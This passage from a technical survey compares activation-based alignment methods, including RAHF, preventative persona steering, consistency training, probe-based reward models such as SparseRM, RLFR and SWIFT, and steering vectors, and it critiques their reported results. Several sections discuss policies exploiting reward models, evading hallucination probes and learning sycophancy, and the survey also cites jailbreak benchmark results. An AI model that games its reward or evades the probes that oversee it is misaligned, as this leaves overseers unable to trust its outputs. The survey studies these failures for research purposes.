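RAHF uses a separate v for every token of every response, rather than training the model along a single preference direction. At another token, A+ = (1.0, 0.9) and A− = (1.1, 0.4) would give v = (−0.1, 0.5), which points partly against the v in the example above. The average of the two is (0.25, 0.15), and shifting both activations along it would bring neither to its target. The LoRA matrices therefore have to learn to compute a different shift in each context. Liu and colleagues did not also train with the average v, so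 their results do not show how much a fixed direction could achieve.

*Representation Tuning* (2024) describes training towards a fixed direction for honesty. Its loss is 0.5 × (1 − c) / 2, where c is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction. An activation pointing along the direction has zero loss, and one at right angles to it has a loss of 0.25. The target does not depend on what the activation represented before, and an activation that matched it perfectly would carry no other information. The method adds a smaller loss on output tokens to stop the text from degenerating. RAHF's target includes the base activation, so a moderate shift can preserve most of the original information. SFT could also use a fixed probe's score as a penalty, but training might then lower the score without changing the behaviour the probe used to track.

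RAHF's teachers learn preferences by ordinary fine-tuning on the probabilities of text. The activation loss has no labels of its own and trains the final model to reproduce a difference that this fine-tuning has already created. RAHF is therefore a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, except that the final model imitates an enlarged difference between two conditions. Its success would not show that the original model's hidden states held preferences missing from its output.

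An ablation shows how much the teaching stage matters. On MT-Bench, plain LoRRA scored 4.41 out of ten and a variant that learned its representations from the chosen responses alone scored 5.22, compared with 5.51 for RAHF-SCIT and 5.74 for RAHF-Dual. Both versions of LoRRA also did worse than RAHF on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

### RAHF compared with SFT, PPO and DPO

Liu and colleagues ran their main tests on LLaMA2-7B, which they first fine-tuned on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of 805 instructions for which GPT-4 picks the tested model's answer over that of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. MT-Bench scores in the table are averages over both turns of 80 conversations. SCIT takes its contrasting instructions from an earlier method, hindsight instruction relabelling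 (HIR).

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | 73.48 | 4.77 |
| HIR | 61.81 | 4.54 |
| PPO | 44.69 | 4.78 |
| DPO | 83.68 | 5.68 |
| RAHF-Dual | 86.98 | 5.74 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 87.44 | 5.51 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that RAHF outperforms RLHF. Their human judges preferred SCIT to PPO in 88 percent of comparisons and PPO to SCIT in 1 percent. But the PPO model was a weak baseline. It scored 29 points below simple SFT on AlpacaEval, whereas the InstructGPT labelers preferred models trained with PPO to models trained with SFT alone.

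The starting point may be part of the reason. The PPO model began as the version fine-tuned on Anthropic's dialogues and apparently never learned to imitate UltraFeedback's chosen responses, while the DPO run's reference model had. Liu and colleagues do not report an AlpacaEval score for PPO's starting model, so PPO may have improved on it.

DPO is the more informative comparison. SCIT beat DPO by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval, about twice the standard error expected from 805 questions. On MT-Bench, SCIT scored below DPO, and Dual scored slightly above DPO. Human judges preferred SCIT to DPO in 41 percent of comparisons, preferred DPO in 21 percent and called 38 percent ties. They preferred Dual to DPO in 35 percent of comparisons, preferred DPO in 22 percent and called 43 percent ties.

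Six volunteers judged 100 dialogues each, and the study reports six comparisons, so each comparison probably rests on about 100 judgments. In that case, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 41 to 21 fewer than two times in a hundred, and one as uneven as 35 to 22 about one time in ten.

RAHF-Dual also scored higher than DPO on a second base model, Mistral-7B. It won 94.19 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 91.63 percent for DPO, and scored 6.06 on MT-Bench, against 5.18. Liu and colleagues do not report results for SCIT or PPO on Mistral.

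RAHF used more data than DPO in these experiments. Liu and colleagues trained both DPO and RAHF's teachers on one part of UltraFeedback, then used another part to match activations for RAHF. Activation matching needs no preference labels, but it exposed the model to additional queries and responses.

RAHF's results also depend heavily on its settings. SCIT's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 87.44 percent at α = 5 to 70.28 percent at α = 1 and 67.50 percent at α = 10, both below SFT. Moving the target layers to the range 20 to 30 reduced SCIT's win rate to 76.25 percent and Dual's to 26.93 percent. Liu and colleagues took their settings from Zou and colleagues instead of searching for them, but they report only one configuration of DPO, which might also have improved with other settings.

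The poor result at α = 1 suggests that RAHF gains most from enlarging the difference between its teachers. HIR, which resembles SCIT's teaching stage on its own, also did much worse than the full method. Too large an α damages the model's writing, but the damage does not show up on some tests. At α = 10, SCIT's AlpacaEval win rate fell by 20 points, while its average on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 57.3 to 57.7.

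At the usual α of 5, SCIT also had a slightly higher average than Dual on those six tests (57.3 against 56.6). Liu and colleagues suggest that separately trained models may represent the same text differently, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's would add that difference to Dual's v. This explanation would also fit the results on ToxiGen, a test of recognising harmful statements, where SCIT scored 67.45 percent, DPO 59.26 and Dual 50.85, but it does not fit MT-Bench, where Dual did better than SCIT.

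RAHF is simpler than PPO because it needs no reward model, value model or sampling during training. DPO does not need these either, and it also avoids the one or two fine-tuned teachers that RAHF requires.

### Adding a trait's direction to prevent learning it

Developers can also use a direction in training to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are difference-of-means directions for traits such as malice, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination. In preventative steering, the developer adds a trait's vector to the activations while fine-tuning on data that might teach the trait, then stops adding it when training ends. Training uses the ordinary loss on output tokens. Unlike RAHF, preventative steering uses one fixed vector and sets no target for the activations.

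Developers can reduce an unwanted trait by adding its vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Suppose that predicting the training responses well requires an activation 3 units along the trait direction, and the model's own activation starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning raises it towards 3. If the developer adds 4 units, the total is too high, and training lowers the model's own contribution towards −1. When the developer removes the vector after training, the model expresses less of the trait than it did at the start.

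In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. Without a defence, training raised the average projection of the model's activations onto the "evil" direction by 5.7. When they added the vector at layer 20 during training, the model's own projection ended 7.0 below where it began.

Another language model graded the answers for malice on a scale from 0 to 100. The undefended model scored 91.7. Preventative steering reduced this to 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. A random vector as long as the one used at strength 2 left the score at 98 percent of the undefended model's, so the reduction depends on the vector's direction.

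Stronger steering also blocks things a developer might want the model to learn. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters and measured how much the model learned to capitalise. Without steering, 99.4 percent of its text was in capitals. At a steering strength of 2, the share fell to 50.8 percent, and higher strengths nearly eliminated the capitals. The method lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

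In a separate experiment without steering, Grant and colleagues changed the training gradient. When they forced the gradient's component along the "evil" direction to reduce the trait, the model's trait score after one epoch was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they deleted that component, the score was 89.6. Changing the gradient along this direction can therefore affect what the model learns, but the model can also acquire the trait without any training signal along the direction.

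*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen models and a Llama model for unintended changes. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, but steering only partly suppressed the traits. Fine-tuning without steering produced trait scores of 89 to 100 percent. At the highest steering strength, scores were still 28 to 76 percent for sycophancy and 70 to 95 percent for hallucination.

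The hallucination vector had a larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. In HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of requests that succeeded fell from 61.0 to 22.0 percent on Llama, from 72.3 to 4.4 percent on the smaller Qwen model and from 91.2 to 6.3 percent on the larger one. Tang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had weakened refusals and that steering largely counteracted this. The sycophancy vector had smaller, inconsistent effects. On Llama, HarmBench success rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, while compliance with unsafe prompts from another benchmark fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be noise.

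### Other losses on activations

Activation consistency training (ACT) has a loss much like RAHF's but uses no preference data. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) pairs a clean question with the same question wrapped in a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong guess or a fictional setting for a dangerous request. ACT trains the model so that its activations on the wrapped prompt match the original model's activations on the clean one. In RAHF's notation, v is the clean activation minus the wrapped one, and α is 1. The loss covers all layers, but only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

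Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether this target would help. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they overwrote the activations on each wrapped prompt with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. Overwriting only a single middle layer gave 65 percent, which means much of the cue's influence bypassed that layer.

They then compared ACT with an output-level method that fine-tunes the model to give its own clean-prompt answer to the wrapped prompt. Across Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, but the output-level method made models better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their refusals. DPO worked extremely well against sycophancy on the smallest model but gave the worst result on Gemini. ACT and the output-level method learn from the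 same prompt pairs, so comparing them is a closer test of an activation loss than RAHF's experiments. The comparison showed no general advantage for training on activations.

ACT can only extend behaviour that the model already shows on clean prompts, so if that behaviour is bad, ACT may reinforce it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen existing misalignment.

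Several safety methods use other activation targets. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), the 2025 method REPBEND increases the separation between activations for safe and unsafe behaviour. RefusalGuard tries to preserve the safety-related structure of a model's activations when developers fine-tune the model for another purpose. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) prunes strongly active abilities such as reasoning, finds the safety features that remain, and trains the model's activations towards them. This method assumes that the model still has usable safety features, whereas RAHF creates its target by teaching preferences.

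DPO-style training can also include a constraint on activations. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a second network to distinguish the policy's last-layer activations on chosen responses from the reference model's, while the policy learns to make them indistinguishable. The second network also learns to distinguish the policy's activations on chosen responses from the reference model's activations on rejected ones. The added loss keeps the policy's activations close to the reference model's, much as a KL penalty keeps its outputs close. RAHF instead moves activations away from the base model's.

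*SafeSteer* (2026) creates a safer teacher by steering a model's activations, then trains the final model to match the teacher's output probabilities on a selected set of safety-related tokens. This reverses the order in RAHF, which trains its teachers on text and its final model on activations.

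## Using directions to compute the reward

RAHF replaces the usual preference-training loss with a target for the activations. Other methods keep DPO or reinforcement learning and replace only the reward model's score with one they compute from the activations of a frozen language model.

The score can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. As N increases, the sample is more likely to contain a response that scores well without being good.

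### Sparse autoencoders and SparseRM

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, build a reward model from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Marks and colleagues used to break activations into a few features. The network's encoder computes

f = ReLU(W_e z + b_e),

where z is the activation and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of f go by the name of latents. They far outnumber the entries of z, but most of them are zero for any one activation. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

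ẑ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + b_d,

where d_i is a fixed direction that belongs to latent i. Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + …).

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the sum penalises using many latents or large ones.

Suppose z = (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The latents (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both rebuild z exactly. The first set sums to 2.8 and the second to 2, so training favours the second, which uses a single latent. Researchers can often match such a latent to a recognisable property of the text. Training the autoencoder takes a great many activations but no preference labels. Liu and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

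To find the directions that matter for preferences, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token of each response, at one layer, and recorded which latents fired (had values above zero). A latent that fires on 40 percent of chosen responses and 10 percent of rejected ones gets a separation score of 0.3. The researchers kept the 128 latents most associated with chosen responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones, then discarded the latents' values and projected the hidden state onto the 256 corresponding directions.

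A small network with one hidden layer of 512 units turns the 256 projections into a score s. Its loss for a preference pair is

max(0, γ − (s_chosen − s_rejected)),

which falls to zero once the chosen response leads by the margin γ. With a linear head, SparseRM would amount to a single preference direction, because a weighted sum of projections is itself a projection onto the weighted sum of the directions. The hidden layer allows more. It can, for instance, count one feature in a response's favour only when another feature is absent.

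The head has about 0.13 million trainable parameters, while the four reward models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA for comparison have 39 to 108 million. That count excludes the autoencoder, which needs training for every layer of interest. The frozen language model must still process every response, so the method reduces the compute needed for training much more than for scoring.

All five reward models learned from only 1,000 labelled examples per dataset. On Gemma-2-9B-it, SparseRM correctly ranked 94.4 percent of test pairs on SafeRLHF (safety comparisons), 90.2 percent on adversarial "red-teaming" prompts, and 93.6 percent on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). It was the most accurate of the five on TruthfulQA and beat most of the others on the other two datasets.

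Liu and colleagues then ran five rounds of DPO. In each round, the policy wrote two responses to every question, one meant to be better than the other, and the researchers discarded the pair if SparseRM scored the supposedly better one lower. Only the order of the scores mattered for this filtering. For Gemma-2-9B-it, filtering with SparseRM raised the SafeRLHF result from 78.1 percent to 79.9, while filtering with the four other reward models gave 78.7 to 79.3. For the 2-billion-parameter version, SparseRM raised the result from 73.4 to 79.5, and the best of the other reward models reached 79.4.

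These percentages measure how often the trained policy gives a higher probability to the safer of two test responses, not how safe its own responses are. With 1,000 test pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the experiment shows that SparseRM performs roughly as well as far larger reward models when labels are scarce, but not that it performs better.

### How much the selected directions contribute

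Liu and colleagues also trained the reward head on other inputs from the same layer. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the selected latents | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Projections onto the selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

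Choosing directions by how often their latents fire adds only 1.4 to 2.9 points over choosing them at random. A few hundred random projections preserve much of the information in an activation with a few thousand entries, and the head can predict the preference from them. SparseRM's accuracy therefore comes mostly from the frozen model's activations and the trained head, and depends little on whether the autoencoder isolated "preference features".

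The evidence for the autoencoder comes from DPO, where filtering with SparseRM gave slightly better policies than filtering with the head that read the whole activation: 79.9 against 78.7 on SafeRLHF, 60.4 against 59.5 on red-teaming and 65.2 against 64.9 on TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a shift between the labelled training responses and the policy's own. They found that the two sets had higher cosine similarity after projection onto the selected directions. But a projection can make two sets of vectors more similar by discarding information, including information about which response is better. The differences between the policies are also small and could be noise.

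Changing the loss function had a larger effect. When Liu and colleagues trained the head to label single responses as good or bad, accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than with the pairwise loss. A Bradley-Terry loss, which also works on pairs, lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points. The activations for two responses to the same prompt share information about that prompt, so a head trained on pairs mainly has to model how the responses differ.

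### RLFR: rewarding a model for correcting itself

SparseRM takes its labels from preference pairs. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, apply a similar idea to hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, and call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT in four stages:

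1. A probe marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim, such as a name or a date. Another probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. When that probability is high, the policy chooses, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short intervention to match.
3. A reward probe estimates the probability that the intervention resolved the error. Retractions and corrections have separate probes, because a correction must also supply a true replacement.
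4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring interventions more probable, over 360 training steps.

To compute the reward, Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's estimate by scores for legibility and for staying on topic, which the original Gemma assigns by reading the text. If all three scores run from 0 to 1, an intervention with a probe estimate of 0.9 and an on-topic score of 0.2 gets a reward of at most 0.18. They also constrain the mix of corrections and retractions to stay near 60 to 40, since the policy might otherwise learn only to retract, which is easier.

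The probes' training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model. Gemini extracted the claims from Gemma's answers to some of the roughly 20,000 questions in LongFact++, a set designed to elicit long factual answers, and checked those claims with web search. It also graded Gemma's attempted retractions and corrections. The probes learned to predict these labels from Gemma's activations, so their information about truth came partly from Gemini and the web. The activations must contain something that correlates with the labels. This could be a judgment about the individual claim or a general pattern, for example that exact dates in obscure biographies are usually wrong.

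RLFR's probes are also not linear directions, because they use attention. They weight the tokens in a span according to the activations before combining them, so the weights change with the text and no fixed vector gives the score. The probe that classifies claims had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data.

Probes are used to reduce cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 training steps with Gemini and web search as the grader would have cost about $344,000. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800, roughly 90 times less. This ratio is approximate, because Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, puts the cost of all 360 steps at about $2,500, and the $3,800 appears to exclude the initial labelling by Gemini. More importantly, the grader used for comparison is unusually expensive. A conventional reward model trained on the same Gemini labels would also avoid a web search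 for every response, but Prasad and colleagues do not report training one.

### Where the 58 percent comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system hallucinates 58 percent less than the original Gemma. That system includes the trained policy and the probes, which keep running while the policy generates text, and it uses best-of-32 sampling to choose each intervention.

For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the trained policy makes about 10 fewer when writing on its own. Inserting the interventions into the answer as the model writes it prevents about 35 more, because later sentences no longer build on an earlier mistake and the model becomes more cautious. The interventions themselves resolve about 13, after subtracting any new errors they introduce, which leaves about 42 false claims.

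Much of the reduction in hallucinations does not require reinforcement learning. According to Goodfire, interventions produced a 24.9-point reduction in the untrained Gemma through their effect on later text. With the same probes and inserted interventions, the untrained model's total reduction was about 31 percent, more than half of the headline figure. The 10 percent reduction in the policy's own hallucinations and the improvement in its interventions during training are the most direct evidence about using activations as a training reward.

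Both the probes and the policy contribute to the remaining errors. At the threshold Prasad and colleagues used, 85 percent of the claims the probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56 percent of the false claims. Of the false claims they caught, the policy corrected 22 percent, properly retracted 36 percent and mishandled 42 percent.

The policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, almost the same as the original model's 63.6, so it did not reduce hallucinations simply by making fewer claims. Gemini picked the policy's answers over the original's in 50.9 percent of 1,000 blind comparisons. On ten standard benchmarks, most scores changed by less than a point, though the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The evaluation has a weakness, because Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and counted the final hallucinations, with much the same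 prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to label some kind of false statement as true, training could encourage such statements and the evaluation would miss them. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand to guard against this.

One experiment bears on the claim that activations contain more information than outputs. The researchers had the original Gemma write 256 interventions for each hallucination, then chose among them either with the reward probes or by asking Gemma to grade its own interventions from 1 to 10. The interventions chosen with the probes were correct nearly 15 percentage points more often. However, as in the experiments by Orgad and colleagues, only the probes were trained on labelled examples.

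### SWIFT: a linear reward for every token

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, compare activations with outputs on more equal terms. Their method, SWIFT, scores a solution to a problem from the activations of the model that wrote it. For every token t, SWIFT joins the activations from all layers into one long vector h_t and computes two linear functions of it, a reward r_t and a gate g_t. A sigmoid keeps the gate between 0 and 1. The score of the whole solution is the average of the token rewards, weighted by the gates:

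R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t.

For example, if one token has reward 2 and gate 0.9, and another has reward −1 and gate 0.1, the score is (1.8 − 0.1) / 1 = 1.7, whereas an unweighted average would be 0.5. Each token's reward is a projection onto a single direction, apart from a scale and a constant, and the gate sets how much the token counts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions have about 270,000 parameters in total.

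Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight sampled solutions to each question. The labels recorded whether the final answer was correct, so SWIFT predicts correctness, not human preferences. They then compared it with six open reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters using best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N solutions. Three language models generated the solutions, and N was 4, 16 or 64. On MATH, a set of competition problems, SWIFT's choices were correct 57.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 52.9 percent for Skywork, the best conventional reward model. On GSM8K, which contains easier word problems, the averages were 89.0 and 85.4 percent.

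SWIFT had an advantage over the six reward models because they were trained on other data, including other models' solutions. Guo and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned one of them, Eurus-7B, on the datasets and solutions from their experiment. It scored 51.1 on MATH and 88.4 on GSM8K. SWIFT's lead over this fairer baseline is large on MATH and negligible on GSM8K.

They also trained the same small architecture on the model's logits instead of its hidden states. Its average on MATH was 52.8, which is 4.7 points below SWIFT. This is one of the few tests that compare hidden states with outputs using the same labels and the same kind of classifier. The logits only reflect the last layer, so part of SWIFT's advantage may come from earlier layers. However, SWIFT performed almost as well with just four of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, averaging 74.5 across three mathematics datasets, against 74.6 with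 every layer.

SWIFT may still rely partly on cues largely unrelated to reasoning. Guo and colleagues found especially high or low contributions at numbers and mathematical symbols, at words such as "answer" and "boxed", and at the marker that ends the model's turn. Solutions to MATH problems conventionally put the final result in a box, so a solution that never reaches a boxed result is probably wrong. A classifier can detect this without assessing the reasoning.

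### Adding a direction to an ordinary reward model

A direction can also adjust a conventional reward model instead of replacing it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, start from the observation that annotators often prefer responses that agree with them, so a reward model can learn to favour sycophancy. They train a linear probe on the reward model's own activations to detect sycophantic responses, then subtract the probe's output S from the reward R:

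R_new = R − λS.

Suppose a flattering response has R = 3 and S = 2, and a frank one has R = 2.5 and S = −1. With λ = 0.5, the new rewards are 2 and 3, so the frank response now has the higher reward. Papadatos and Freedman set λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward across responses to the same prompt, so the original reward still had more influence.

The probe needed only about 400 labelled examples. In the first dataset, the sycophantic answer was always the one that agreed with the user, so a probe trained on it alone learned to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions with known answers, where agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. The final probe classified 94 percent of test examples correctly at layer 16.

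Papadatos and Freedman asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one. Best-of-N sampling with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion as N rose to 32. When the probe's penalty was added to the reward, this dependence shrank as N rose. Sampling with a second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. They did not run reinforcement learning against the new reward, and they leave the penalty's effect on other qualities to future work. They also caution that earlier research found probes to be brittle.

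LEGEND, by contrast, uses a direction to prepare the reward model's training data. Ordinary preference pairs record which response is better but not by how much. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *LEGEND*, estimate the difference from activations and add it to the Bradley-Terry loss as a margin m:

−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

With a margin of 1, a score gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary pair with the same gap. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when one response is much safer than the other.

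Feng and colleagues compute their safety direction as a difference of means. They collect harmful answers to harmful questions from a language model without safety training, pair each with a stock refusal, and average the differences between the last-token activations. They then project the difference vector of every preference pair onto this direction, sort the results into ten bins of equal size, and give the bins margins from 0.1 to 1. The existing label still determines which response counts as safer, so a pair whose projection contradicts its label only gets a small margin.

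Across four reward models, these margins raised average accuracy by 2.05 points on one safety dataset and by 2.34 on another. Margins from an ensemble of three specially trained reward models gave similar gains of 1.89 and 2.62 points but took 72 to 276 minutes to produce, compared with 21 to 23 minutes for LEGEND. When Feng and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the annotating model instead of the 7-billion-parameter one, the two smallest reward models did worse than with no margins.

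GPT-4 judged responses chosen by best-of-N sampling for 100 questions. LEGEND's reward models usually won more often than those trained without margins when N was 128 or 256, but sometimes lost when N was 32 or 64. In those losses, Feng and colleagues found that the LEGEND reward model had picked responses that were harmless but unrelated to the question. A direction built from stock refusals may well measure how far a response avoids the subject, and a safety score based on it would then favour evasive answers.

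### Steering a model that acts as judge

In *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) ask a language model whether a response meets a criterion and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward, rather than a score read off a direction. They change the model's activations while it judges. They first use up to 130 labelled examples to compute the average output of each attention head (one of the components that move information between tokens) when the model is about to give the correct verdict. A search procedure selects the heads that matter, and the researchers insert the averages at those heads for every new response.

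In the paper's 2025 preprint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a plain prompt chose the better response in 71.97 percent of pairs on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Fine-tuning it with LoRA on 130 labeled examples raised this to 73.56 percent, and inserting activations computed from the same number of examples raised it to 77.24 percent. With 12 examples, inserting activations gave 76.06 percent. On the benchmark's hard chat questions, however, the activation method scored slightly below the plain prompt.

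Chai and colleagues also tested whether their method resists known biases. They took pairs of correct and incorrect answers and had another model make the incorrect ones longer, better formatted or more positive. With a plain prompt, Qwen chose the correct answer in only 1.41 percent of the length pairs. After 80 examples of the same kind of pair, the steered version chose it in 78.37 percent. Because the incorrect answer in these pairs is always the longer one, a judge can do well by preferring short answers, and the main results include no pairs in which the correct answer is longer. A second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, reached only 49.24 percent on length, no better than guessing.

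### Is a small probe harder to exploit?

Prasad and colleagues offer a reason to expect benefits from these methods beyond lower costs. A full reward model can represent an enormous range of scoring rules, and many of them fit a limited set of labels. Some of those rules agree with people on the training data but fail elsewhere, and training a policy on them will lead it to outputs where they fail. A probe on existing features can represent far fewer rules, so it is less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data, provided that the model already represents the property being scored.

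The argument holds for accidental patterns in the data, and the results with 1,000 labels or fewer are consistent with it. But even if a probe can learn fewer rules than a large network, the rule it does learn can still be exploitable. If chosen responses are usually longer, the probe may learn a direction for length, which is about as simple a rule as it could find. Labels that confuse two properties will cause errors in a small probe as surely as in a large network, as happened with agreement and sycophancy in Papadatos and Freedman's first dataset.

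The complete scoring function is as complicated as a conventional reward model, because the text passes through all the layers of the frozen model below the probe before it is scored. A policy that searches for high-scoring text can exploit errors in those layers too. A linear score also ignores any change in the activations at right angles to its direction, so qualities the probe doesn't measure can get worse without lowering the score. This is presumably why RLFR needs separate scores for legibility and relevance, and LEGEND's harmless but irrelevant answers show what can happen without them.

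Guo and colleagues' results provide an indirect test for over-optimisation, which should make accuracy fall as N rises. The table shows the percentage of correct choices among Ministral-8B's solutions to AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions. A randomly chosen solution is correct 56.6 percent of the time.

| Reward model | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
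| UltraRM-13B | 58.4 | 51.4 | 48.0 |
| Skywork-8B | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Eurus-7B, fine-tuned | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| SWIFT | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 |

With 64 solutions to choose from, Eurus picked a correct one less than half as often as a random choice would have, while SWIFT, a small probe, improved as N grew. Fine-tuning Eurus on solutions from the experiment stopped its decline almost completely without changing its size, so most of the failure came from training data that did not match the solutions it had to score. The fine-tuned Eurus still levelled off while SWIFT kept improving. The same happened on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, where SWIFT went from 55.4 to 62.6 and the fine-tuned Eurus from 51.8 to 50.2. Size is not the only difference between the two, since SWIFT reads the activations of the model that wrote the solution and Eurus reads only the text.

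Best-of-N sampling is also a mild form of optimisation. Choosing the best of 64 responses moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most about 3.2, and it can only select from responses the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can move the distribution much further. Of the methods here, only RLFR uses reinforcement learning to train a policy against an activation-based reward, which it computes on a frozen copy of the model. Hallucinations, as counted by Gemini, kept falling for most of the run. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the intended behaviour was easier for the policy to learn than evading the probes, but accept that more optimisation might change this.

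Their experiment did not include a conventional reward model, so it cannot show which kind of reward is harder to exploit. To find out, researchers would have to train a probe and a full reward model on the same labels, optimise a policy against each until both policies were equally far from the reference model, and compare the results using a judge that supplied none of the labels.

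## Adding learned preference directions to a frozen model

A reward changes what a user sees only if it is used to train the policy or to choose among finished responses. Steering needs neither step because it changes the activations as the model generates text. Steering can only bring out behaviour that the frozen model is already capable of. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the goal as making a model do reliably what it can already do some of the time.

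The simplest methods add the same vector at every token, and more adaptive ones compute the change from the current activation.

### PaLRS: an average difference

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, obtain a vector from 100 preference pairs without any training. Their method, PaLRS, runs the chosen and rejected responses through the model without the questions. It records the residual stream at the chat-template tokens that follow the text, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For each of these positions, at each layer from roughly a third of the way up the network to nine-tenths, it computes a difference of means:

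r = μ_chosen − μ_rejected.

PaLRS then picks the candidate that has the largest dot product with the average chosen activation, and stretches it to the length of that average. During generation it adds the result to the activation x of every token at the same layer:

x_new = x + α · (|μ_chosen| / |r|) · r.

Suppose μ_chosen = (3, 4), which has length 5, and μ_rejected = (2.2, 3.4). Their difference is r = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and stretching it to the length of μ_chosen gives (4, 3). With α = 0.4, PaLRS adds (1.6, 1.2), which is twice r, so an activation of (1, 2) becomes (2.6, 3.2). At α = 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation.

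For each of five models that already had some instruction or preference training, La Cava and Tagarelli computed one vector from pairs of mathematics answers and another from pairs of programming answers. In these pairs, "preferred" mostly means "correct". The table shows the percentage of GSM8K mathematics problems and HumanEval short programming tasks that the models solved before and after steering.

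| Model | GSM8K, mathematics vector | HumanEval, code vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 34 → 41 | 38 → 48 |
| Llama 3B | 62 → 70 | 60 → 67 |
| Llama 8B | 72 → 82 | 78 → 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 → 53 | 15 → 23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75 → 77 | 52 → 60 |

All ten scores rose. La Cava and Tagarelli used shortened benchmarks with an average estimation error of up to 2 percent, so the two smallest gains may not be real. The other gains may be overstated, because the table uses the best settings from a grid search over the random sample of 100 pairs, the token position, the layer and α. They describe no separate data for this search, and settings chosen because they scored best on a test usually do less well on new problems.

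The vectors may also capture more than the skills they are named after. The code vector raised OLMo's GSM8K score to 78, one point higher than the mathematics vector did, but it lowered Llama 1B's score from 34 to 31. Scores on five tests of general knowledge and reasoning changed little on average, except for Llama 3B, which lost about 3 percent with the mathematics vector.

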